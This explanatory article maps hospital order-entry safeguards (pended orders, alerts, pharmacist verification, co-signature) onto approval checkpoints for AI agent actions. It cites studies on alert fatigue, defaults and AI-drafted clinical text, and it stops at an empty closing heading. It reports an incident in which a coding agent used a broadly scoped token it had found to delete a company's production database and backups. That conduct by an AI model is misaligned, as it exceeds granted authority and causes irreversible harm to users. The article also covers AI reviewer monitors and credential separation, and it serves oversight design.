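# How to stage an AI agent's actions between proposal and execution: evidence from hospital order entry

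## How does a hospital order become an action, and what are the matching steps for an AI agent?

An order entry system (computerized provider order entry) is the hospital software in which clinicians enter orders for drugs, tests and treatments. American hospitals began to adopt these systems in the 1990s, and a 2009 federal law sped up their spread by tying government payments to the use of electronic records. Helsinki University Hospital introduced Finland's first fully linked version between 2018 and 2021 (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, 2023). The software carries each order through a series of stages, and a person or a program can stop the order at most of them.

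An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or the world, such as sending messages, changing records, running commands or placing orders. Whoever builds or deploys one has to decide which actions wait for approval, who or what reviews them, and when to interrupt a person. Hospitals have faced the same decisions for decades, and researchers have counted the errors their safeguards catch. In both settings, a checkpoint is any point between proposal and execution where a person or a program can stop an action.

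### One drug order, from draft to dose

The example below is an order to give a ward patient co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic in the penicillin family, by injection. Practice differs between hospitals, so the steps described are a composite. The order must name the patient, drug, dose, frequency, route, date and time, and prescriber. These requirements come from *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that sets conditions for hospitals in the federal insurance programmes.

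Someone first prepares the order, often without the authority to give it. A pended order is complete and saved but has no effect until an authorised person signs it. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research ID Med Orders*, a set of instructions for drug trials, a study coordinator selects the drug, completes the details and clicks "Pend". The order then waits on the chart for a physician's signature, so the coordinator also sends the chart to the physician's electronic inbox and preferably pages the physician as well. Pended orders can also expire. Alberta's provincial record system, described in Connect Care's *Ordering*, deletes a saved inpatient order after 72 hours if its author marked it ready for review, and after 36 hours if not.

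The prescriber opens the draft, sees its details, and can accept, edit or delete it. Signing turns the draft into an instruction. Around the time of signing, the software compares the order with the patient's record and may show an alert, which warns of an allergy, an interaction with another drug, a duplicate order, or a dose too high for the patient's age or kidney function. A recorded penicillin allergy should trigger an alert here. An interruptive alert holds up the work until the clinician responds, but the clinician can usually override it and go ahead with the order. Only a hard stop prevents this, for example by requiring a call to the pharmacist.

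A supervisor may have to co-sign an order written by a trainee. This can mean approving the order before anyone acts on it, or signing it during or after the work. Under Northern Light Health's *Medical Student Proposed Ambulatory Orders*, nobody can carry out a medical student's order until the supervising physician has signed it. At Munson Healthcare, staff can order and complete a urine test under an approved standing order, and send the order to the provider for co-signature during or after the work. Connect Care calls the first arrangement "second sign", where the order is hidden from everyone downstream until the physician signs, and the second "co-sign", where colleagues can see the order and work on it immediately. In August 2026 Alberta moved some procedural orders entered by surgeons' office assistants from "second sign" to "co-sign", provided that the assistant uses an order set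 the surgeon has personalised, which means the surgeon makes most of the decisions in advance when preparing the template.

The next step is verification, in which a pharmacist reviews the signed drug order before the pharmacy releases the drug. CMS expects this review for every order before the first dose, except in emergencies. The pharmacist compares the order with the patient's whole drug regimen, checks the dose, frequency and route, and looks for duplications, interactions and allergies. The pharmacist raises any doubts with the prescriber and documents the outcome. According to Shermock and colleagues, pharmacists in most Finnish hospitals verify only certain orders, on weekdays and after the fact, and nurses can give the drug before anyone has verified the order. In Helsinki, prescribing errors rose and became more visible after the new system arrived, and doctors and nurses asked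 the pharmacists to extend their checks to weekends.

Many American wards keep their drugs in locked electronic cabinets linked to the order record. A nurse cannot take out a routine drug until a pharmacist has verified the order. The lock physically enforces this check, even if the nurse has not read the pharmacist's objection. Nurses can use an override to get antidotes and other urgent drugs.

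At the bedside, the nurse scans the drug's barcode, the patient's wristband and a staff badge, as *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* describes. The software compares the drug, patient, dose, route and time with the order, and records who gave what. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* covers one British ward, where a nurse had picked up co-amoxiclav tablets when the order was for an injection. The scanner showed a warning, and the nurse swapped them. But scanning can't detect a mistake in the order itself. If the prescriber chose the wrong drug and the pharmacist missed it, the drug will still match the order, and after the injection the only check left is to monitor the patient.

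### One agent action, from proposal to log

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old customer records out of a company's database. The agent searches the tables, decides that "old" means older than seven years, and writes a command to delete every matching row. At this point the command is a proposal. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for running AI-written workflows, treats a proposal as an uncommitted candidate that carries its target, operation and assumptions. Here, the seven-year cut-off is an assumption that the user never stated.

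A staged action is one that an agent has fully specified and the software holds until a checkpoint lets it run. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a process very close to pending a hospital order. When the agent calls a tool that needs approval, the software records an approval request instead of running the tool. It passes the request to the surrounding application with a saved copy of the agent's state. After a person or a policy approves or rejects the request, the agent resumes from where it stopped, even if that is hours later.

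An automated check may come before any person sees the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Actions that only read or search go straight through, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review in the version history. Nearly everything else, including a command to delete database rows, goes to an automated reviewer, here a second AI model, which allows or blocks the action in place of a person. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so that those explanations cannot sway its decision. For example, it blocks a mass deletion of remote code branches when the user has asked only to "clean up old branches", because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. By the same reasoning, it should block the seven-year deletion.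 After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

When a person makes the decision, the request is usually a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. A prompt that shows only the command gives the user little information about how many database rows will be deleted or whether a backup exists. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose that the software assemble a fixed set of evidence for each type of action, show it to the reviewer, and let the reviewer approve, edit or reject the action.

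Their design also deals with a gap between approval and execution. If the agent itself holds the database password, it can run a command without approval, or run a different command from the one the reviewer saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the password to a separate component, which runs the command only if it exactly matches the approved version, so any later change voids the approval. On a ward, the locked cabinet similarly restricts access to the drug, and the bedside scanner checks the drug against the order. Many coding agents have neither safeguard, because they run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials. So far the evidence for this design concerns only its feasibility. The researchers tested it on synthetic workflows and on 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not compare it with an approval system in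 live use.

The last step is logging. In *Mnemosyne*, the software writes the admitted action to a permanent log before releasing it, so that no action takes effect outside the system without an entry.

| Hospital stage | Who acts, and what they can stop | Matching agent stage | Who or what acts, and what they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (pend) | Nurse, student or coordinator drafts the order; it has no effect yet | Proposal and staging | Agent specifies the action; software holds it |
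| Sign | Prescriber accepts, edits or deletes the draft | Approval | User accepts, edits or refuses the action |
| Alert | Software warns; prescriber can usually override | Automated check | Rules or a second AI model allow or block |
| Co-sign | Supervisor signs before or after the work; only the first can stop it | Second approval | A senior person, where the builder provides for one |
| Verify | Pharmacist holds the drug back and queries the prescriber | Separate review | A reviewer other than the user or the agent blocks or queries |
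| Dispense | Cabinet stays shut until verification | Release of credentials | Separate component withholds the password |
| Scan | Software compares drug and patient with the order; nurse corrects | Match check | Software compares the command with the approved version |
| Give | Nurse gives the drug, or withholds it | Execution | Software runs the command |
| Record and monitor | Staff watch for harm and can stop later doses | Log and monitoring | Staff can trace, and sometimes undo, the action |

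The steps match only loosely in places. A pharmacist checks an order after the prescriber has signed it, whereas an agent's automated check often runs first and determines whether a person gets involved. Several professionals handle a drug order, each with their own training and view of the patient, while the user may be the only person involved in an agent's action.

### Asking too much and asking too little

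Agent builders could put a permission prompt in front of every action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They note that one request to rework a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. People tire of this, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of the prompts they get. Hospitals call the same problem alert fatigue. People who receive many alerts, especially uninformative ones, become less responsive to them, and clinicians override most of the alerts they see.

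The alternative is to never ask for confirmation. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that runs a platform for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company's founder put much of the blame on the surrounding systems, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent had found an access token with broad permissions, much like a hospital worker finding the medication cabinet unlocked. The hosting service then let a single call erase the data and the backups without confirmation, as if a hospital let staff carry out an order that nobody had verified.

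Three quantities describe where a checkpoint sits between these two failures. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful or mistaken. The catch rate is the share of those actions that the checkpoint stops. The false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops or flags.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 percent. A checkpoint with a catch rate of 80 percent stops 80 of these and lets 20 through. With a false-stop rate of 5 percent, it also stops 495 of the 9,900 acceptable actions. The reviewer therefore sees 575 stops, and about one in seven is for a harmful action. If the agent improves until only 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the same checkpoint catches 8 and still raises about 500 false stops, so only about one stop in 63 is for a harmful action. The number of harmful actions that get through falls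 from 20 to 2, but the reviewer has much less reason to take any one stop seriously.

On the British ward, the scanner gave 14 warnings for 243 scanned doses, and only the co-amoxiclav warning pointed to an error. If the other 242 doses were all correct, the remaining 13 warnings make a false-stop rate of about 5 percent. The catch rate is harder to calculate because a count of warnings leaves out every wrong dose that scanned without one.

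### Three jobs for one checkpoint

A checkpoint can catch errors, make a named person answerable for the action, and leave a record from which someone can later work out what happened. US hospital rules require a single step that serves all three purposes. *42 CFR 482.24*, in a copy from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), requires practitioners to date, time and authenticate every order promptly. Under CMS guidance, the person who wrote an entry must take a specific action to confirm that it is accurate and that it is theirs or their responsibility.

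In practice, a sign-off may do only some of its jobs. When the urine test at Munson is already complete, the provider's co-signature can still assign responsibility and add to the record, but it cannot prevent an unnecessary test. The physician Victoroff (2012), in *Electronic health records*, satirizes this with a mock statement from a junior doctor who signs orders and results all day and regards the function as "purely ceremonial". This is sign-off without review, meaning approval given without examining the thing approved. It still puts a name on the chart, which a lawyer may later treat as proof of careful study.

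Approval records can also lack necessary details. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the action Alice approved or which policy applied. For the database deletion, a useful entry would include the exact command, the number of rows it matched and the evidence on Alice's screen. An investigator could then see that the prompt never mentioned the seven-year cut-off, but the entry would not restore the rows or show whether Alice had read the prompt.

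## When someone else has prepared the order, does the person who signs it review it?

A physician receives a pended order with the drug, dose and frequency filled in, and a user receives a staged action as a finished command. Signers who don't have to type the order could concentrate on whether it is right, but they could also lose their main occasion to think about it. Hospital researchers have found signs of both effects. Which effect occurs seems to depend largely on who made the underlying decision and what happens if the signer does nothing.

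### A nurse types and a physician countersigns

*Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* (Kazemi, Fors and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of entering orders on the 17-bed neonatal ward of a teaching hospital in Hamadan, Iran. Newborns' doses depend on their weight, age and kidney function, which can change during a single stay, so dosing errors are common. The researchers followed 158 newborns who received antibiotics or anticonvulsants, 69 in one two-month period and 89 in another.

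In the first period, from December 2007 to February 2008, resident physicians (qualified doctors in specialist training) typed their orders into the computer, and a nurse verified and countersigned each one. The residents found the typing slow and resisted it. In the second period, from July to September 2008, a resident wrote each order on paper, a nurse typed it in, and the resident checked and countersigned the electronic version.

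The software checked doses in both periods. If a dose or frequency was wrong for that baby, a warning gave the reason and a recommended dose, and the resident could accept the advice or ignore it. Warnings appeared while the resident was typing in the first period, but only when the resident came to countersign in the second. The nurses never saw them, because the physicians did not want nurses to see their mistakes.

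| | Physician types, nurse countersigns | Nurse types, physician countersigns |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs ordered | 2,357 | 2,297 |
| Dose and frequency errors made | 419 (17.8%) | 372 (16.2%) |
| Errors stopped by a warning | 106 (4.5%) | 186 (8.1%) |
| Errors stopped later by staff | 12 (0.5%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Errors that reached the patient | 301 (12.8%) | 175 (7.6%) |
| Warnings followed | 136 of 312 (44%) | 232 of 339 (68%) |

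The rate of errors that reached patients fell by 40 percent. The residents made only slightly fewer errors than before, and that decrease could be due to chance. But the warnings stopped half of all errors in the second period, up from a quarter in the first.

People caught few errors without a warning. In the first period, 313 errors got past the software, and staff stopped 12 of them (about 4 percent) before the baby received the drug. A nurse had countersigned those orders, but the ward had designed that check mainly to catch typing slips and wrong menu choices.

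Kazemi and colleagues offer several explanations for the improvement. Residents who no longer had to type may have had more attention for the warnings. They also had a second look at their own orders before signing, and they had helped to design the new method. The table fits the first explanation best. If the second look had had much effect by itself, the total number of errors or the number stopped by staff should have changed noticeably, and neither did.

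The residents had already written these orders on paper, and the nurse only typed them. Each resident signed their own orders, so they could compare the screen with what they had meant to order. The study therefore provides little evidence about signers who first see the decision in the finished draft, as people approving an agent's action usually do.

The before-and-after design also limits what we can conclude from the 40 percent. The study had no control group, and in the roughly five months between the two periods, the residents gained experience and may have come to trust the software more. Everyone knew about the study, and residents who disliked typing had a motive to make the new method look good, though the researchers found no evidence that they did so. One researcher reviewed the charts from both periods and could tell them apart, since only the second included handwritten orders.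 The results make it unlikely that nurse entry did serious harm on this ward, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the switch in roles.

Residents let through about as many overdoses in the second period (67) as in the first (65), so the improvement came entirely from fewer underdoses and fewer doses given too often or too seldom. The overdoses did become milder, and those of at least twice the correct dose fell from 16 to 5.

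The new method also introduced an error that could not happen with the old one. In 22 cases the paper and electronic orders did not match, often because a resident had accepted a warning and corrected the dose on screen but not on paper. An agent that keeps both a plan and a staged command could create the same mismatch if the user corrects only one.

### A box that is already ticked

On the Hamadan ward, the prepared order repeated the signer's own choice. Order entry systems can also fill in a choice the signer has not made, such as a ticked box for a blood test or a quantity already entered for a painkiller. These defaults take effect unless the clinician changes them.

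*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 hospital studies of defaults and similar design changes. In one study, a hospital wanted clinicians to check the platelet count after a platelet transfusion, so it changed the test from "optional" to "preselected" in its order set, a prepared list of orders for a common situation. The share of patients for whom clinicians ordered the count rose from 7 percent to 59.4 percent. The researchers then restored the old setting to check whether the change had caused the increase, and the share fell to 7.5 percent.

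For about half of the patients, then, the setting of one box determined whether they got the test. The figures don't show whether the clinicians saw the tick and agreed with it each time or didn't notice it. But they evidently didn't favor the test strongly enough to order it once the tick was gone.

Other hospitals saw similar changes. One added an antiseptic mouthwash to its admission orders as an automatic item, and the share of patients prescribed it rose from 55.3 to 90.4 percent. Another removed heart monitoring from the defaults in an order set, and the share of patients with an order for it fell from 79.1 to 21.3 percent. The effect was more mixed when a hospital set its opioid discharge prescriptions to start at 10 or 20 tablets. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets doubled to 43.3 percent, but the average number of tablets did not change.

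Raban and colleagues report that all nine changes to defaults improved care. None of the underlying studies was rated at low risk of bias, though the effects are large and bias would not easily explain the platelet reversal. The improvements also depended on the designers picking sensible defaults, since a bad default would spread just as well. In *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, surgeons said they read a preset quantity partly as a sign of what is appropriate. One resident said "We’re very hardwired to believe Epic," referring to a widely used record system.

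Yet clinicians do not sign every order that has been preselected for them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an interruptive alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when the physician opened the chart, with a blood-pressure drug and a blood test already ticked. It fired 1,243 times over a year. Physicians overrode it 59.6 percent of the time and postponed it another 14.6 percent.

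Clicking "accept" only moved the ticked orders to a holding area, where the physician could sign, pend or cancel them. Physicians signed about a third of the orders to start one of the two main types of drug, but only 12 to 14 percent of the orders to raise the dose of one. They accepted the blood test at 28.2 percent of alerts and signed 32.5 percent of the accepted orders, so about one alert in eleven led directly to a signed order.

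The alert's timing is a simpler explanation for these figures than physicians examining the prepared orders and rejecting most of them. The alert appeared at the start of the visit, and one physician complained of having never met the patient. Physicians gave reasons such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" for many overrides. They also often acted later by another route. In the alert group, 49.9 percent of patients received treatment in line with the advice, compared with 34.6 percent in the group whose physicians never saw the alert.

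The effect of doing nothing also differed between the two designs. A clinician who ignored the ticked platelet count ordered it by signing the rest of the set, whereas a physician who accepted the blood-pressure alert and then got distracted ordered nothing. Many people left things as they were in both cases, so whether the patient had an order depended on the software's design.

Some physicians did sign without meaning to. Samal and colleagues examined eight drug orders that physicians had later cancelled as errors. Four of the errors came to light because the patient got in touch. One patient had noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The physician replied that there may have been a misunderstanding. Four is a small number, but this method misses any mistaken signature that nobody notices afterwards.

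### Making refusal harder than approval

A hospital can go further and require the signer to give a reason for declining an order. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* (Symecko, Schnoll and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called "pend and send" for two gynaecology practices in Pennsylvania. Software searches the records for patients who qualify for genetic testing because of their own or their family's cancer history. If a patient doesn't respond to messages, the research team prepares an unsigned order for a genetics consultation and sends it to the clinician's inbox. The clinician can sign it there without opening the patient's visit record, but must give a reason if they decline it.

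The designers chose this arrangement to make use of people's preference for leaving things as they are, and the clinicians they consulted asked for a recommendation they could sign quickly. The document is a study plan, so it has no results yet. The team intends to count how many pended orders clinicians sign within a month. That will measure uptake but not review, since a clinician who reads every chart and one who clears the inbox between patients could produce the same number.

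Easy approval is reasonable for this order. After the clinician signs, a scheduler calls the patient, who then talks with a genetic counsellor, so a patient whom the software selected by mistake can still decline at either step. The same design would be dangerous for an agent's request to delete a database, because there would be no further chance to prevent the loss after the signature.

Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee thought either. Physicians had to give a reason to override the blood-pressure alert, but not to choose "remind me next visit". They chose that option 182 times, sometimes at several visits in a row, and the researchers suspect that some did so to avoid giving a reason.

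### Messages drafted by AI

An AI model can draft an entire piece of work, including the medical judgment in it. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, so the researchers could measure how often the physicians caught them.

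Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only five noticed the problem with the sick child. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

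At least 65 percent of the physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but at most 45 percent sent the draft unedited. So at least a fifth edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as proof of review would have recorded these drafts as reviewed, even though the errors remained.

Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75 percent thought its drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that a run of good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

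The study was small, with 20 participants and four errors, and nobody's health depended on the replies. All the participants worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and if harmful drafts are rarer in practice, physicians could well be less vigilant than they were here.

Clinicians seem much more critical of AI drafts in live use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three live pilots in which clinicians used between 12 and 20 percent of the drafts. In one pilot, use later reached 36 percent after nurses joined. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise describes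 a nearly universal need to edit drafts before sending them.

Low use of the drafts in a pilot does not show that clinicians catch the errors in them, because the usage rate does not measure how many errors remain in the drafts that people send. In the simulation, the physicians' task was to review a draft, whereas a clinician at work can ignore it and write a reply or send none. Many drafts were never needed. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which covers 75 health professionals in New York, the software drafted a reply to every message, although 80 percent of the messages received no response. Clinicians also reject drafts for their tone or length.

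Those errors can be serious. Hu and colleagues describe a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which physicians judged that about 7 percent of the AI-drafted replies risked severe harm or death if sent unchanged. When physicians started from the drafts, their replies became longer and more alike, which suggests that the drafts influenced what they wrote as well as saving them typing.

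Careful review also uses up the time that drafts should save. In one live trial, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians at a rural health system. The quick options for a clinician under time pressure are therefore to discard the draft or send it unchanged, and neither involves much checking.

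### Orders drafted from a recorded visit

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Some now also prepare orders for a clinician to sign. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes one of these, Hyperscribe, made by Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe transcribes the audio, picks out the instructions, and converts them into structured actions such as prescriptions and laboratory orders.

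*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition among six teams that tested how well AI models extract orders from transcripts of 100 simulated consultations. The task requires some judgment. In one example, a doctor starts a patient on a heart-failure drug, asks for a blood test in about a month, and tells the patient to continue with omeprazole. The heart-failure drug and the blood test count as new orders, but omeprazole does not, because the patient already takes it and the doctor did not explicitly renew it.

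The main score, match F1, combines the share of true orders that the model found with the share of its proposed orders that were real. If a doctor gave ten orders and a model proposed ten, of which eight matched, the F1 would be 80. The winning team scored 81.8, so its model could still miss real orders and fabricate others. A matched order can also contain the wrong dose, because a match requires only that the descriptions share enough words.

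Some of the errors would be hard to see in a finished draft. Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) note in a related paper, *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, that models sometimes merge several laboratory tests into one order when the physician lists them together. The physician would then see a plausible order for blood tests and have to remember how many they had asked for.

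More recent figures are no higher. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, ran the same task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and got a match F1 of about 70. The model scored only 76 even when they gave it the correct list of orders, so much of the shortfall comes from wording and scoring. A score of 70 therefore doesn't mean that 30 percent of the orders were mistaken.

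In their study of 3,000 real primary care visits, an AI model sorted the facts missing from AI-drafted notes by cause. It traced about a third to information held only in the patient's record, such as current doses, and another third to examination findings that nobody had said aloud. Better transcription would not supply either kind. Only 15 percent of the missing facts were in the transcript but left out by the drafting model. The study concerned notes, but an order drafted from the recording alone would have the same gaps. For example, a doctor who says "same dose as before" has clearly decided on a dose, but the recording doesn't include it.

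Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the notes, and many of the failures were in allergy and medication information. Two products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one consultation the clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly withdrew it, but two products recorded it as given. If a scribe drafted an order from the same misreading, the clinician would be asked to sign for a treatment they had just decided against.

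The 31.3 percent depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers reject any supposed error that they could reasonably defend, and a physician later upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings. With more lenient instructions, the same reviewer accepted 79 percent of the supposed errors instead of 9.3 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained a failure. If a hospital compares two products on their published error rates, the difference could easily come from how each rate defines an error.

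Human review removes many transcription errors. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in notes made by speech recognition. They add that reviewers may find omissions especially hard to spot. Studies seldom measure how much effort review takes, though clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

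For orders, the crucial data are still missing: how often a clinician at the end of a real visit signs, corrects or rejects what an AI tool has pended, and how many wrong orders get through. The extraction tests only compare a model's list with a reference list.

### What to prepare and what to leave open

The evidence favours letting the signer decide first and preparing the order for them afterwards. In the database example, the user asked the agent to remove "old" records, and the agent chose a cut-off of seven years. If the agent writes the full command and then asks for approval, the user is in the same position as the physicians reading AI drafts. If it asks how old a record must be before writing the command, the user can check the command against their own answer, as the residents in Hamadan could.

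Such questions need to be few. Cohen and colleagues let their system ask up to five short questions before finalising a draft. When the researchers removed parts of the transcripts, the questions raised the match score for orders from about 52 to 66. The questions did not help when the transcripts were complete. In tests on notes and billing codes from real visits, about 9 percent of the questions made the draft worse. Most often, the system had asked about something already settled or had rewritten the draft after an answer that added nothing. A simulated clinician who knew the correct answers replied to every question, so a busy human clinician would probably benefit less.

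A draft can also show where each part came from. The order-extraction competition required models to list the lines of conversation behind every order, which would let a physician check a dose against what was said. The winning system scored only 63 out of 100 on listing these lines, so the physician would need to check the references too. For a fact nobody mentioned, the screen would have to show the relevant entry from the patient's record. Showing sources seems a sensible use of preparation, though none of these studies tested whether it helps the signer catch more errors.

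Source references don't help the signer notice an order that the draft leaves out. To catch an omission, the signer needs a record, made before seeing the draft, of what they intended to order, like the paper orders in Hamadan. A physician who has written down three tests will notice if the draft contains only two.

A draft starts to replace the signer's judgment when it fills in a choice the signer has never considered and the software treats silence as agreement. This can be acceptable for a routine blood count that the hospital has already decided most patients should have. If an action is costly or hard to undo, the software should execute it only after the signer approves it, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. The agent should leave the seven-year cut-off blank for the user to fill in.

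## Does a supervisor's co-signature catch errors?

In a teaching hospital, doctors in training (residents) write most of the orders, and a supervisor sometimes co-signs them. The most senior supervisor is the attending physician, who is ultimately responsible for the patient's care. No published study appears to count the errors that attendings catch by co-signing residents' electronic orders. The nearest count comes from a Paris hospital where supervisors had to approve medical students' orders in advance and corrected about one in five. The remaining evidence is indirect: the rules on signatures, the number of orders a supervisor would have to read, and a randomised trial of closer supervision on ward rounds.

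### Before or after, one by one or in batches

Medical students' orders at the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) wait for a co-signature, as they do at Northern Light Health, but at MUSC an intern, resident or attending can sign, according to its *Documentation by Residents and Interns* (2024). An intern is a first-year resident, so the person checking may have little more training than the student. The same rules say that when an attending writes an order in an emergency, the junior doctor responsible for the patient should co-sign it. This is probably to make sure the junior doctor knows about the order, rather than to check the attending's judgment.

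Strong Memorial Hospital's *8.01 General Patient Care Orders Policy* (2018) sets different co-signature rules for different kinds of orders. A supervising physician must review and authenticate a student's order before staff act on it, unless the delay would endanger the patient. In outpatient clinics, a provider has 24 hours to co-sign orders that other staff entered on the provider's behalf. For a few requests, such as a chaplain's visit or a wound consultation, the nurse names the attending as the ordering provider. The attending doesn't have to co-sign these orders and may not know about them, so the attending's name on one isn't evidence of review.

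The policy also sorts orders by risk. Medical scribes, unlicensed staff who type for a physician, may enter orders for blood tests and drug refills, which take effect once the physician signs. They may not enter orders for new drugs or CT scans, even for a physician to sign later.

Some systems collect several orders for one signature. Western Health's *Co-sign Medical Student Order Proposals* (2023), an Australian hospital guide, describes a system that puts all of a student's laboratory and imaging orders in one message. It reminds doctors to check the orders thoroughly and confirm that the tests and clinical details are correct. The reminder is sensible, but how thoroughly the orders are checked still depends entirely on the doctor.

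### What the rules require

Federal rules do not generally require attendings to co-sign residents' orders. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) leaves that decision to state law and hospital policy, but it sets conditions for a valid signature. A physician can't authenticate an entry that nobody has transcribed yet or that the software can't display, and a hospital can't treat an entry as signed because the physician didn't respond by a deadline. Signers may not let anyone else use their signing codes.

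These conditions ensure that signers had the chance to read the entries they vouch for. But inspectors enforce the rules by checking a sample of patients' records for dates, times and signatures, so they can spot a missing signature far more easily than an order that was signed without being read. One signature can also cover an entire electronic order set, including every option the physician selected.

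CMS expects more of a practitioner who signs for an off-duty colleague. The substitute should know the patient's condition, hospital course and treatment plan, and takes responsibility for the order being complete, accurate and final. This comes close to requiring a review, but the guidance doesn't describe how anyone would confirm that the review took place.

ACGME, which accredits American residency programmes, defines three levels of supervision in its national training standards, *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026). Under direct supervision, the supervisor is present or watching remotely. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is immediately available to help. Under "oversight", the supervisor provides feedback after the care is given. First-year residents must start with direct supervision, and programmes must specify when any resident has to contact a supervisor. The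 supervision requirements don't include a countersignature on orders.

Until 2012, practitioners had 48 hours to sign a verbal order (one that a nurse or pharmacist takes down by phone or in person), unless state law set a different limit. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) removed this deadline but still required practitioners to sign "promptly". CMS estimated that the simpler process would save hospitals $80 million a year. Ohio State University's *Order writing privileges* allows 21 days in at least some cases.

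One member of the public asked who would now catch errors in the orders. CMS replied that hospitals should keep verbal orders to a minimum and that the person taking an order should read it back. Read-back is a better safeguard against a misheard dose because it happens before anyone gives the drug. However, CMS based its decision on public comments, and most commenters found the deadline burdensome and saw no matching gain in safety. CMS gave no figure in its reply for the errors that signatures had been catching, so its decision is weak evidence that signatures caught none.

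### Students' orders in Paris

*Evaluating the Impact of Computerized Provider Order Entry on Medical Students Training* (Wack, Puymirat and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised teaching trial at the Georges Pompidou European Hospital. The hospital's software blocks students' orders until a senior doctor approves them. In the trial, final-year students placed real orders at the bedside, and chief residents discussed the orders with them after the round.

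In the first three months, 11 students placed 1,193 orders. They cancelled 97 themselves, and 36 urgent tests went ahead without prior review. The chief residents reviewed the remaining 1,060 and corrected 202 (19 percent), including nearly a quarter of the drug orders.

Most of the 49 drug corrections were small, such as a different dose or time of day. In 11 cases the supervisor cancelled the drug, twice because the patient already had a prescription for it. Two of the recorded corrections changed nothing, and five replaced the drug with another of the same class, which could reflect the supervisor's preference as much as a student's mistake.

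The trial shows that a supervisor who holds and reads an order can find a good deal to change. But we can't calculate a catch rate from it, because nobody independently checked the 858 orders that the supervisors approved unchanged. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The chief residents had volunteered and agreed to set aside time for reviewing, and Wack and colleagues say that teaching this way was not yet common in the hospital because of the extra work. Orders waited an average of 1 hour 25 minutes for a decision, which is acceptable for a routine blood test but not for urgent treatment.

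### How many orders would an attending have to read?

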